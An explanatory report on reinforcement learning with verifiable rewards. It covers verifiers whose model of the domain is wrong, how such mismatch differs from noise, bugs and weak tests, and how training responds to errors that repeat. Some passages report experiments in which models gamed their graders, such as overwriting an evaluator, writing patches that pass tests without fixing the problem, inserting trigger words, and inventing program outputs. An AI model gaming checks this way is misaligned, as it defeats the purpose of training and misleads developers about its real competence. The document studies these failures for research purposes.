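# Training AI Against a Verifier Whose Model of the Domain Is Wrong

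## What a verifier is and what it assumes about its domain

A verifier is a program that checks a response and accepts or rejects it. Developers use verifiers to train language models by rewarding the answers that pass. Often the program compares the model's answer with an answer key. Where no key exists, it has to compute the right answer itself or test the one given, and either way it needs some account of the subject, such as equations of motion, the text of a statute, the rules of a logic, or the energies of atoms in a crystal. Every such account simplifies the subject. The simplification does no harm over some range of questions, but beyond that range the program regularly returns wrong verdicts.

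Training of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its attempts instead of having it imitate worked examples. The term RLVR dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models. Before then, a language model's reward usually came from a reward model, a second neural network that had learned people's preferences from human judgements. The Tulu 3 team replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and kept the rest of the procedure. They used it on roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of mathematics problems and instructions whose constraints a program can test. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way of refining reasoning models. Barber and Denain, who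 interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that tasks with graders, typically automatic ones, have become central to how the leading laboratories train their models.

### One training step

The system in training is the policy. For a given question it gives every possible response a probability, and it answers by drawing one response according to those probabilities. The reward is the number that the verifier returns for that response, here 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Training changes the policy's internal parameters so as to raise the expected reward, which Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write as

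$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ a response from the policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and $R(x,y)$ the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 this is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. Correctness enters the formula only through the verifier.

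The usual way to raise this quantity is group-relative policy optimization, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), at that time with a learned reward model and not a checker. It works by comparison. For one question the policy produces a group of $G$ responses (16 in DeepSeek's later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025)), and the verifier gives each response a reward $r_i$. The trainer then computes each response's advantage, which is the distance of its reward from the group average in units of the group's standard deviation:

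$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Finally, the trainer adjusts the parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the adjustment small, the training objective limits how far one step can usefully shift a response's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

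Suppose the question is how fast a ball is moving when it hits the ground after a fall of 20 metres. The verifier is a simulator without air resistance. The simulated speed is 19.8 metres per second, and the verifier accepts any answer within 5 percent of that. The policy produces four responses:

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 19.8 m/s | 1 | +1.73 |
| 14.0 m/s | 0 | −0.58 |
| 9.9 m/s | 0 | −0.58 |
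| 5.3 m/s | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the accepted response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the size of an advantage depends partly on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four in the variance gives 1.5 and −0.5. The signs, which set the direction of learning, stay the same, so 19.8 still becomes more probable and the other three answers less probable.

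If all four responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2 or 3 percent of the time.

### Why developers train on checkers

Verifiers are attractive mostly for practical reasons. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, notes that the reward takes little computation and needs no human annotation, and that researchers have widely assumed it is hard to game. Avoiding annotation matters because training can require millions of graded responses. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps with 512 responses in each, or about 5.3 million graded responses in total. Over that run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics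 test, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. A fixed program also gives the same response the same verdict every time, so a developer can rerun a check and trace how it reached its verdict.

DeepSeek had another reason to prefer rules to a learned reward model. In its experience, large-scale training against a neural reward model encourages reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more computation.

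For subjects with few ready-made questions, a verifier with a built-in model of the subject can supply the answers as well as check them. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) used mechanics problems generated with MuJoCo, a program that computes how bodies move under forces and constraints. Several language models were trained on about 6,400 of these problems and no real-world physics questions. On 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, the score of a model with 32 billion parameters rose from 19.8 to 25.2 percent, a gain of about four problems, and that of a model with 3 billion rose from 5.7 to 13.2 percent. So training on simplified physics can help a model solve real physics problems, though olympiad problems idealize the world in much the same way as the simulator does.

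"Cheap" here refers only to the cost of running the verifier. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a single training task costs $200 to $2,000 to write, and robust graders took many rounds of revision.

### The three parts of a verifier

A verifier has three parts. The encoding translates the question into a form the program can process. The model of the domain is the set of rules from which the program derives its result. The acceptance rule sets what a response must match and how closely, and the permitted distance is called the tolerance. For the falling ball, the encoding is a height of 20 metres and a start from rest, the model is gravity without air, and the acceptance rule is agreement within 5 percent.

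Prabhudesai and colleagues encode each problem as a scene description that compiles into MuJoCo's input format, simulate the scene with MuJoCo's mechanics, and accept a numerical answer within 5 percent of the recorded value. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the proof assistant Lean, in which a formal statement encodes the question, a logic called dependent type theory is the model, and a trusted core program, the kernel, accepts only a valid proof of that exact statement. A benefits rule written as code takes a family's circumstances as data and applies the statute to them. If used as a verifier, it would accept a response that gives the same entitlement as the code. A stability check for crystals estimates the energy of a proposed arrangement of atoms and accepts the arrangement if its energy is no more than a set margin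 above a line drawn through the most stable known competitors.

Materials scientists call that line the convex hull. *CrystalFormer-CSP* (2025) defines the hull as formed by all known stable structures of the chemical elements in question, and a candidate's energy above the hull as the difference between its energy and the hull's. The candidate's energy is often approximated too. *CrystalReasoner* (2026) estimates it with MatterSim, a neural network that replaces a much slower quantum-mechanical calculation. The model of the domain then contains two approximations, because the list of known structures is incomplete and the energies are estimates.

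Law has the shortest history as a source of reward, but the practice of writing it as a program is older. This practice is called "rules as code", which the OECD defines as an official version of the rules that computers can process (quoted in Beeck Center, 2023). *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for writing law as code, which its designers used for the French family benefits computation, but not to train anything. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes formally verified law as a training reward. Training has already been done in a related domain. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain the decisions of executable access rules, which allow or block a request based on ten facts about it.

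Prabhudesai and colleagues chose a 5 percent tolerance to allow for numerical approximation in the simulator, but it also hides any error in the simulator's physics that stays below 5 percent. In some subjects a single cut-off fits badly because correctness comes in degrees. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve the differential equations of physics. Two such programs can both run and still differ in accuracy by orders of magnitude. They therefore treated the tolerance as uncertain. The reward for a program with error $L$ is the probability that $L$ falls within a randomly drawn tolerance, which equals $\exp(-L/T)$, where $T$ sets the scale of acceptable error. The full graded reward beat a reward given only for running without fault by 8 to 13 percentage points. *MatMind* (2026) also uses a graded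 reward for crystals, with full reward up to a lower energy threshold, none from an upper one, and a curve in between.

### True verdicts and the domain of validity

The true verdict on a response is the one that a perfect verifier would give. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, write $V$ for the verifier in use and $V^*$ for the perfect one. They note that $V^*$ is often too expensive to run, or technically out of reach, and that developers therefore train on the cheaper $V$. A false positive is a wrong response that $V$ accepts. A false negative is a correct response that $V$ rejects. Gupta and Joshi express the two as rates:

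$$\rho^+ = P(V \text{ accepts} \mid \text{response wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(V \text{ rejects} \mid \text{response correct})$$

Both rates depend on what the developer counts as "correct." Gupta and Joshi point out that if the developer wants sound reasoning as well as the right final answer, a right answer from faulty steps is also a false positive. In some of the problems used by Prabhudesai and colleagues, a solver could wrongly treat a sliding block and the wedge beneath it as one solid body and still get the right number. They therefore simulated each scene again with a component removed or a joint fixed in place, and discarded the problems whose answer did not change, about 15 percent of the total.

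A verifier's domain of validity is the range of cases in which its model gives the right verdict. In the falling-ball example, if the ball is steel and 5 centimetres across, air resistance lowers its final speed from 19.8 to about 19.6 metres per second. That is well inside the tolerance, so every reward in the table is right. If it is a 100-gram beach ball 40 centimetres across, it hardly accelerates after the first five metres and lands at about 5.3 metres per second. The simulator still returns 19.8, so the rewards stay the same, but the accepted response is now a false positive and the answer of 5.3 is a false negative. The training step therefore makes the wrong answer more probable and the right one less probable.

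Here one missing term in the physics causes both errors. Some theoretical analyses, including that of Moya and colleagues, assume for simplicity that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which is false in this example. The edge of the domain depends on the verifier's tolerance as well as on the simulator. From a height of 150 metres even the steel ball lands more than 5 percent slower than the simulated value, and with a stricter tolerance the errors would start at a lower height.

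Some developers try to detect where a verifier's model stops being reliable. In MuJoCo scenes, a block may hit a pulley or slide off its plane when the problem described no such event, so Prabhudesai and colleagues cut the recording where a body's acceleration jumps at least five standard deviations from its local average. The crystal verifier in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) abstains when it has fewer than 12 reference structures near the hull for comparison, which removes the candidate from the training signal. It also gives the lowest reward to any structure that appears to lie more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom below the hull, because its developers treat such a result as a failure of the energy model. *CrystalReasoner* has no such limit and gives extra reward to structures below the hull, since its developers hope to find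 new stable crystals. An energy estimate below the hull could reflect either a new stable crystal or a model failure, and the estimate alone is not enough to tell which.

Arunkumar and colleagues could map their verifier's whole domain of validity because only 124,416 different requests are possible under their access rules. They deleted one rule at a time from the verifier's copy and counted the decisions that changed. Deleting the least influential rule changed 2.3 percent of decisions, and deleting the most influential changed 10.1 percent. Such a complete map is rarely possible. A physics engine or a benefits statute has no complete list of cases, so its users seldom know exactly where its domain of validity ends.

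Outside that domain, a verifier with no bugs may still be wrong because its model does not fit the case. This report calls that fault model mismatch. Training still rewards the policy there for agreeing with the verifier's model.

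## How a wrong model differs from noise, bugs and weak tests

A verifier may return wrong verdicts because its model of the domain is wrong, its program has a bug, its answer key has a mistake, or the policy has altered it. These faults need different repairs, and several standard precautions against bugs and noise do nothing about a wrong model.

### A throw judged without air resistance

Suppose a policy must choose the angle at which to launch a ball at a target 60 metres away. The ball leaves the ground at 30 metres per second, and a throw is correct if it lands within 5 metres of the target. The checker computes the landing distance with the textbook formula for flight without air:

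$$d = \frac{v^2 \sin 2\theta}{g}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the angle and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For 20.4 degrees the formula gives 60 metres, so the checker accepts that angle.

Now suppose that drag, the resistance of the air, reduces the range by a fifth, roughly what it does to a baseball at this speed. The throw at 20.4 degrees lands at 48 metres, 12 metres short, so the checker was wrong to accept it, which is a false positive. To reach 60 metres in air, the ball needs an angle that would carry it 75 metres without air, which is 27.4 degrees. The checker predicts 75 metres for that angle and rejects it, which is a false negative. One missing term causes both errors, as with the beach ball.

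Below 45 degrees, the checker accepts only throws between 18.4 and 22.6 degrees, but the throws that land near the target are between 24.3 and 31.2 degrees. Because these ranges do not overlap, the checker rejects every low throw that lands near the target and accepts only low throws that miss.

Rerunning the check gives 60 metres again because the program did its arithmetic correctly the first time. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found the same problem when they audited nine benchmarks that test whether AI systems can apply written rules. One benchmark covers how much property a debtor can protect from creditors. For a car worth $8,200, it gave $4,450 as the most that one provision could protect, but its final answer protected the whole car under that provision. Rerunning the code reproduced the inconsistent values.

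A developer could easily miss the fault in the throwing checker. Suppose a test set has 1,000 throws, of which 950 are at 10 metres per second and travel at most 10 metres, and 50 are like the one above. Drag grows with the square of the speed, so it shortens the slow throws by only two or three percent, or about 25 centimetres. With a tolerance of 5 metres, an error that small almost never changes a verdict. Even if the checker is wrong about all 50 long throws, its measured accuracy is still about 95 percent.

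A test set of only long throws could also make the checker look more accurate than it is. If the test angles are spread evenly between 0 and 45 degrees, the checker judges about three quarters of them correctly, because most angles miss the target with or without air. All of its errors are on throws that hit the target or throws that earn the reward.

### A definition of model mismatch

An exact definition needs two more verdicts besides the program's own, $V$, and the true one, $V^*$. $V_M$ is the verdict that follows from the verifier's account of the case if the program makes no mistake in computing it. $V_W$ is the verdict that the same verifier would return with an accurate account in place of its own and everything else unchanged. The program's verdict is a model mismatch when

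$$V(x,y) = V_M(x,y) \neq V_W(x,y) = V^*(x,y)$$

In words, the program applies its account faithfully, the account leads to the wrong verdict, and correcting the account would be enough to fix the verdict. For the throw at 20.4 degrees, $V$ and $V_M$ accept while $V_W$ and $V^*$ reject. If $V$ differs from $V_M$, the program has a bug or something has interfered with it. If $V_W$ still differs from $V^*$, the error comes from something outside the account, such as a tolerance so wide that it accepts misses.

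The "account" includes both the rules and the encoding of the question, because either can omit a term. A physics engine may be able to simulate drag, but if the scene description has no entry for it, the simulated ball still lands at 60 metres.

The definition applies to single verdicts, and a verifier with wrong rules can return a correct one. Xiao and Cai give an example from a set of tax cases, in which the statute grants a $2,000 exemption for the taxpayer and another for each dependent. Alice has one dependent, her father Bob, so her exemptions total $4,000. The benchmark's reference program counted Bob twice and omitted Alice, which also makes $4,000, so the tax was right and there is no mismatch on her return. The same rules would grant nothing to a taxpayer without dependents, although the statute grants $2,000.

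### Where the other faults enter

Gupta and Joshi locate verifier errors at four points in the training loop:

- the reference answers, which may be wrong or incomplete
- the extraction of an answer from the response, and the verifier's configuration
- the checker, test suite or judge itself
- any access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its environment

Under this scheme, model mismatch usually counts as a fault in the checker itself, as do bugs and weak tests. The scheme shows a developer where to look but does not distinguish between the three. The throwing checker could have any of the faults below.

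| Fault | In the throwing example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A loose cable flips one verdict in ten, whatever the angle | Repeating the check and taking the majority |
| Wrong answer key | Someone typed 16 metres for a target at 60 | Correcting the key |
| Extraction error | The program reads "27.4" as 274 | Correcting the parser |
| Bug in the checker | The code treats degrees as radians | Correcting the code |
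| Weak test | The program checks the distance but not the direction | Adding the missing check |
| Tampering | The policy overwrites the computed landing point | Blocking access |
| Model mismatch | The physics leaves out drag | Changing the physics |

This section follows Egashira and colleagues in calling an error random if, for a given true verdict, it doesn't depend on the question or the response. When the physics is accurate but the cable is loose, a throw at 27.4 degrees earns an average reward of 0.9 and a throw at 20.4 degrees earns 0.1, so the better throw still earns more over many attempts. When the physics leaves out drag, the better throw earns 0 and the worse one earns 1 on every attempt.

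A wrong answer key may be a single slip, but it may also come from a program that got a rule wrong. One benchmark in Xiao and Cai's audit asks how much tax a person owes. The tax form says to enter zero on a certain line if the subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the answer keys left this instruction out. In one case it carried −$1,090 forward, so the key showed a refund of $387 instead of $703 owed, and the scorer marked the right answer wrong. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 keys. An audit that only compares responses with the key cannot find such an error, because the comparison itself works correctly.

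Whether that missing instruction is a bug or a mismatch depends on what the developers meant the program to compute. Another part of the same benchmark does apply the instruction, which suggests a slip. If the developers had left it out deliberately to keep the program simple, the same code would correctly implement a wrong model. The rewards would be the same either way, but comparing the code with its specification can reveal only a slip. To find a deliberate omission, someone would have to compare the specification with the tax form. Programs that encode law often have no specification apart from the law itself, so bugs and mismatches are harder to tell apart in law than in physics.

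Extraction errors can be large and have nothing to do with the subject. In another benchmark that Xiao and Cai examined, the scorer deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the acceptance rate for each of three models by more than 80 percentage points on the same answers.

An office task in the same audit has a weak test. The agent has to tell each manager what the equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right totals but the opposite budget decision, and these got full credit. The evaluator checked the totals correctly but did not check the decision.

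Tampering changes which program judges the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model could overwrite its evaluator, and the share of attempts that did so reached 99.9 percent. A developer can look for such overwriting in the logs. A policy that answers 20.4 degrees is giving the answer that the checker's physics implies. It hasn't interfered with anything, so it leaves no trace of tampering.

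### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

Formal proof provides a hard case for the definition. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) recounts that Nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs, accepted it too.

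The bug arose because Lean's kernel skipped a check that the logic requires for one unusual kind of definition. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the kernel could therefore be made to accept any theorem, including a contradiction. Lean's developers received a report of the bug on 28 July and had a fix ready one hour later.

By the definition above, this is a bug. Lean's logic, correctly applied, rejects the disproof, so $V$ and $V_M$ differ. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, likewise calls it an implementation bug and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The fix changed the program but not the logic. A policy in training would have received full reward for a wrong proof, as it might under a mismatch, so the reward alone would not have shown which fault was present.

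Paulson is pessimistic about second checkers, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that had got past a proof assistant's own kernel. De Moura's account, published two days later, is more encouraging. The disproof passed only an older version of Nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. An AI system from OpenAI then helped to find several more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and Nanoda caught all of them. De Moura has the better evidence. A second implementation does catch bugs, unless both programs have bugs that let the same false proof through. But it cannot catch a mismatch between the model and the domain, so two flawless programs for flight without air will both put the ball at 60 metres.

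In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* a Lean kernel with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the underlying set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel, though the compiler and other supporting software could still contain some. But such a proof shows only that a program follows its stated logic, not that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) ran six kernel checks on a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, and it passed all of them.

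### Test suites on the border

Programming tasks are harder to classify. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. If a test suite omits the inputs on which a program fails, it accepts a wrong program even though every expected output is right. The expected outputs contain no errors to correct, so by the definition this is a weak test rather than a wrong model.

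Weak tests resemble a wrong model in that their errors repeat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and compared these tests with an extended suite of about 105 per task. A wrong program that passes the three tests passes them every time, so the error does not average out as random error does.

More tests of the same kind improve a weak suite, but more throws computed without air would not improve the throwing checker. Calling the small suite a very crude model of the task, in which a program is correct if it handles three inputs, is defensible, but it would hide this difference and make every incomplete check a mismatch. However, extra tests bring errors of their own. Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extended ones, and could confirm only 47.6 percent of them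 as wrong.

Overly strict tests come closer to a true mismatch. SWE-bench Verified, like many collections of programming tasks, takes reported problems from real software projects and judges new fixes by the tests that accompanied the original fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviews 138 of its tasks that a model often failed and finds that in 35.5 percent of them, the tests required new fixes to match details of the original. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so valid solutions that use another name fail.

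SWE-Gym, a similar collection meant for training, has the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to examine the tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found errors in 1,091 of them, or 55 percent. It counted an error only when the tests had rejected an actual alternative fix that the models judged reasonable. The paper points out that a test for the exact wording of a message is fair when it guards a project against later changes, but wrong as a reward for someone who has never seen that wording. In this report's terms, fixes written from the problem description alone fall outside the test's domain of validity.

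Their repair supports this diagnosis. In 184 tasks they added the missing requirement to the problem description and, with one exception, left the tests unchanged. The model they were training then passed the repaired tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed level. A developer can therefore fix some mismatches by changing the problem to fit the verifier. This would also work for the throwing checker if the problem stated that the ball flies in a vacuum.

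### If every model is wrong

Every model leaves something out, so one might object that every verifier suffers from mismatch and that the term picks out nothing. The definition avoids this because it asks about verdicts. If drag took only 1 percent off the range of the throw, the checker would still accept angles from 18.4 to 22.6 degrees, and the truly correct ones would run from 18.6 to 22.8. The physics would still be wrong, but the verdicts would be wrong only in two strips, each less than a third of a degree wide. What matters is how often the policy's responses fall where the verdicts are wrong:

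$$m(\theta) = P_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,V_M(x,y) \neq V_W(x,y)\,\right]$$

In this formula $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, as in the training objective, not an angle. The rate $m$ depends on both the policy and the verifier. If drag takes away a fifth of the range, a policy that always throws at 10 degrees gets only correct verdicts, because the ball falls far short with or without air. Once the policy has learned to throw at 20 degrees, every verdict is wrong. Egashira and colleagues note that the rates of false positives and false negatives stay constant during training when errors are random but can shift when errors are systematic. A rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate at the end.

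In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how much a verifier's failure rate depends on the model writing the responses. The experiment concerned weak tests, but the same dependence applies to a verifier whose model of the domain is wrong. Rajan asked AI models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tests for 22.4 percent of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same tests did so for 57.8 percent of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Both rates are for models told to look for flaws in the tests. Rajan also checked 873 passing patches from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which differed in text from the reference fix, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent of them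 to be wrong.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The trigger can be rare at first, since training makes whatever the checker accepts more probable. An untrained policy that picks angles below 45 degrees more or less at random already throws between 18.4 and 22.6 degrees about one time in eleven. The same missing term would hardly matter for a policy that only faces 10-metre throws.

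## What training does with errors that repeat

Random errors affect a policy very differently from errors that repeat. Researchers understand random errors fairly well, so the effects of random errors are a baseline for judging those of errors that repeat.

### Random error and Youden's J

Suppose a verifier errs at random, with a false positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false negative rate $\rho^-$. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average, and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is Youden's J (unrelated to the training objective $J_R$):

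$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+$$

The first term is the true positive rate, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 for one that is always wrong. For the loose cable in the throwing example, J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

J scales the learning signal because training compares responses within a group. Subtracting the group's average removes whatever the verifier pays to every response alike and leaves only the gap between correct and wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the expected gap in advantage:

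$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

Here $a$ is the share of responses that the verifier accepts. If one throw in four is correct, the loose cable gives $a = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.458$, so the gap is 1.75, compared with 2.31 for a sound cable. The noise weakens the signal by about a quarter but doesn't change its direction.

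From this gap, Rad and colleagues work out how the share of wrong responses to a question, $w$, changes when training proceeds in very small steps:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Every factor except J, including the learning rate $\eta$, is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts by chance. The size of J determines the speed, and at J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

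They tested these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems while flipping test results at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
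| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning reverses around J = 0, as the equation predicts. The last row may exaggerate the effect, because responses that ran past the length limit received no reward, which would have lowered J further.

Rad and colleagues also conclude that noise with a positive J changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The evidence for this is weaker. Their noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the idea with two small Qwen models on school mathematics, and the gap in accuracy persisted even with many more responses per question. One possible reason is the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty, so the two balance at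 a lower accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove this for a fixed penalty in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, and the equations in *Rate or Fate?* give the same result once they include one.

J also doesn't fully predict how random errors affect training. Gupta and Joshi describe a Llama model that collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. They also cover an experiment in which a Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a standard test after training on purely random rewards, where J is 0. Researchers still disagree about whether the model gained because it had seen the test questions before or because the limit on each training step reinforced habits it already had.

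In the two rows at J = 0.3, false positives appear to do more harm than false negatives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does not clearly support this. It covers 25 combinations of the two error rates, mostly with one run each. Training with a verifier that rejected half of the correct programs and accepted 5 percent of the wrong ones gave a best reward of 0.896, compared with 0.878 when the two rates were swapped. With 15 percent in place of 5, the first arrangement gave 0.860 and the swapped one gave 0.886.

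### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A developer who knows both error rates can undo random noise on average. El Mansouri and colleagues replace the verifier's reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

In the loose cable example, the corrected reward is 1.125 for an accepted throw and −0.125 for a rejected one. A correct throw, accepted nine times in ten, therefore averages 1, and a wrong throw, accepted one time in ten, averages 0. The usual division by the group's standard deviation would cancel the correction, so the method either omits that division or uses an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without noise. In one test, the verifier accepted 20 percent of wrong answers and rejected 30 percent of correct ones. A small Qwen model scored 65.9 percent on school mathematics when trained without the correction, 70.6 percent with it, and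 74.3 percent with a noiseless verifier.

*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) offers two corrections for verifier errors. The backward correction rescales the reward and needs both the false positive and false negative rates. The forward correction reweights the training updates and needs only the false negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a developer can estimate that rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected responses to a small second verifier.

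Both methods assume that errors are random, but a checker with a wrong model repeats the same errors. The throwing checker always accepts the miss at 20.4 degrees and always rejects the hit at 27.4. If J is positive, the corrected reward increases linearly with the original, so the miss still gets a higher reward than the hit. If J is negative, the correction reverses every verdict, and a hopeless throw at 5 degrees then gets the same reward as the hit. The correction changes the scale or sign of all rewards together, so a rejected hit always gets the same reward as a rejected miss.

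Wrong answer keys show the same weakness in practice. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that training on wrong answers left a model 8 to 10 percent worse on mathematics than training on a correct key. Some earlier studies had reported that models learn almost normally even when every answer in the key is wrong, but Zhu and Kang found correct answers in the supposedly wrong data and removed them before measuring the effect. Real annotators' mistakes lowered performance by 5 to 12 percent on a task of turning questions into database queries. The wrong mathematics answers came from the model's own errors, which the policy is likely to repeat. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed on this data even with the true error rates.

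### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added repeating errors to a verifier. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check answers to these sums exactly, so they could track correctness separately from reward. Each run had 500 steps, with 256 responses per step and four responses per question, and used new questions throughout.

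Some of the verifiers flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers that used a particular formatting mark, accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the true one, or accepted any response containing a chosen word. The table shows the share of new questions that each trained model answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
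| No planted error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100 percent of the truth | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
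| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The damage took three forms. In a delay, correctness lags behind the clean run but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Random errors and the formatting error caused delays, though OLMo ended well short of the clean run when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The two tolerances and "Certainly" caused plateaus, and "python" caused a collapse. The pattern held over three repetitions and in a larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

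False negatives did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them. When the verifier rejected correct answers that contained the formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and then learned normally. When it rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and caught up late in training. Models can only avoid false negatives this way if the verifier still accepts some form of the correct answer.

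With the tolerances, learning stalled because the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so almost all responses in a group earned the same reward and the advantages vanished. With "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution. With "python", they wrote code they could not run, made up a number as its output, and gave that number as the answer.

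Qwen answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly before training with the "python" verifier and 0.6 percent afterward. J does not predict this collapse. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so its J was 1 minus the false positive rate and could not be negative. The theory of random errors predicts that correctness rises when J is positive and does not change when J is zero.

### Conditional advantage

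"Certainly" and "python" earned the same false reward, but they tend to appear in different kinds of response. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would have under the true verifier. Suppose two of four responses to a question are correct, so each correct response has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A trigger that appears only in the two correct responses has a conditional advantage of +1, one that appears only in the two wrong responses has −1, and one that appears in one correct and one wrong response has 0.

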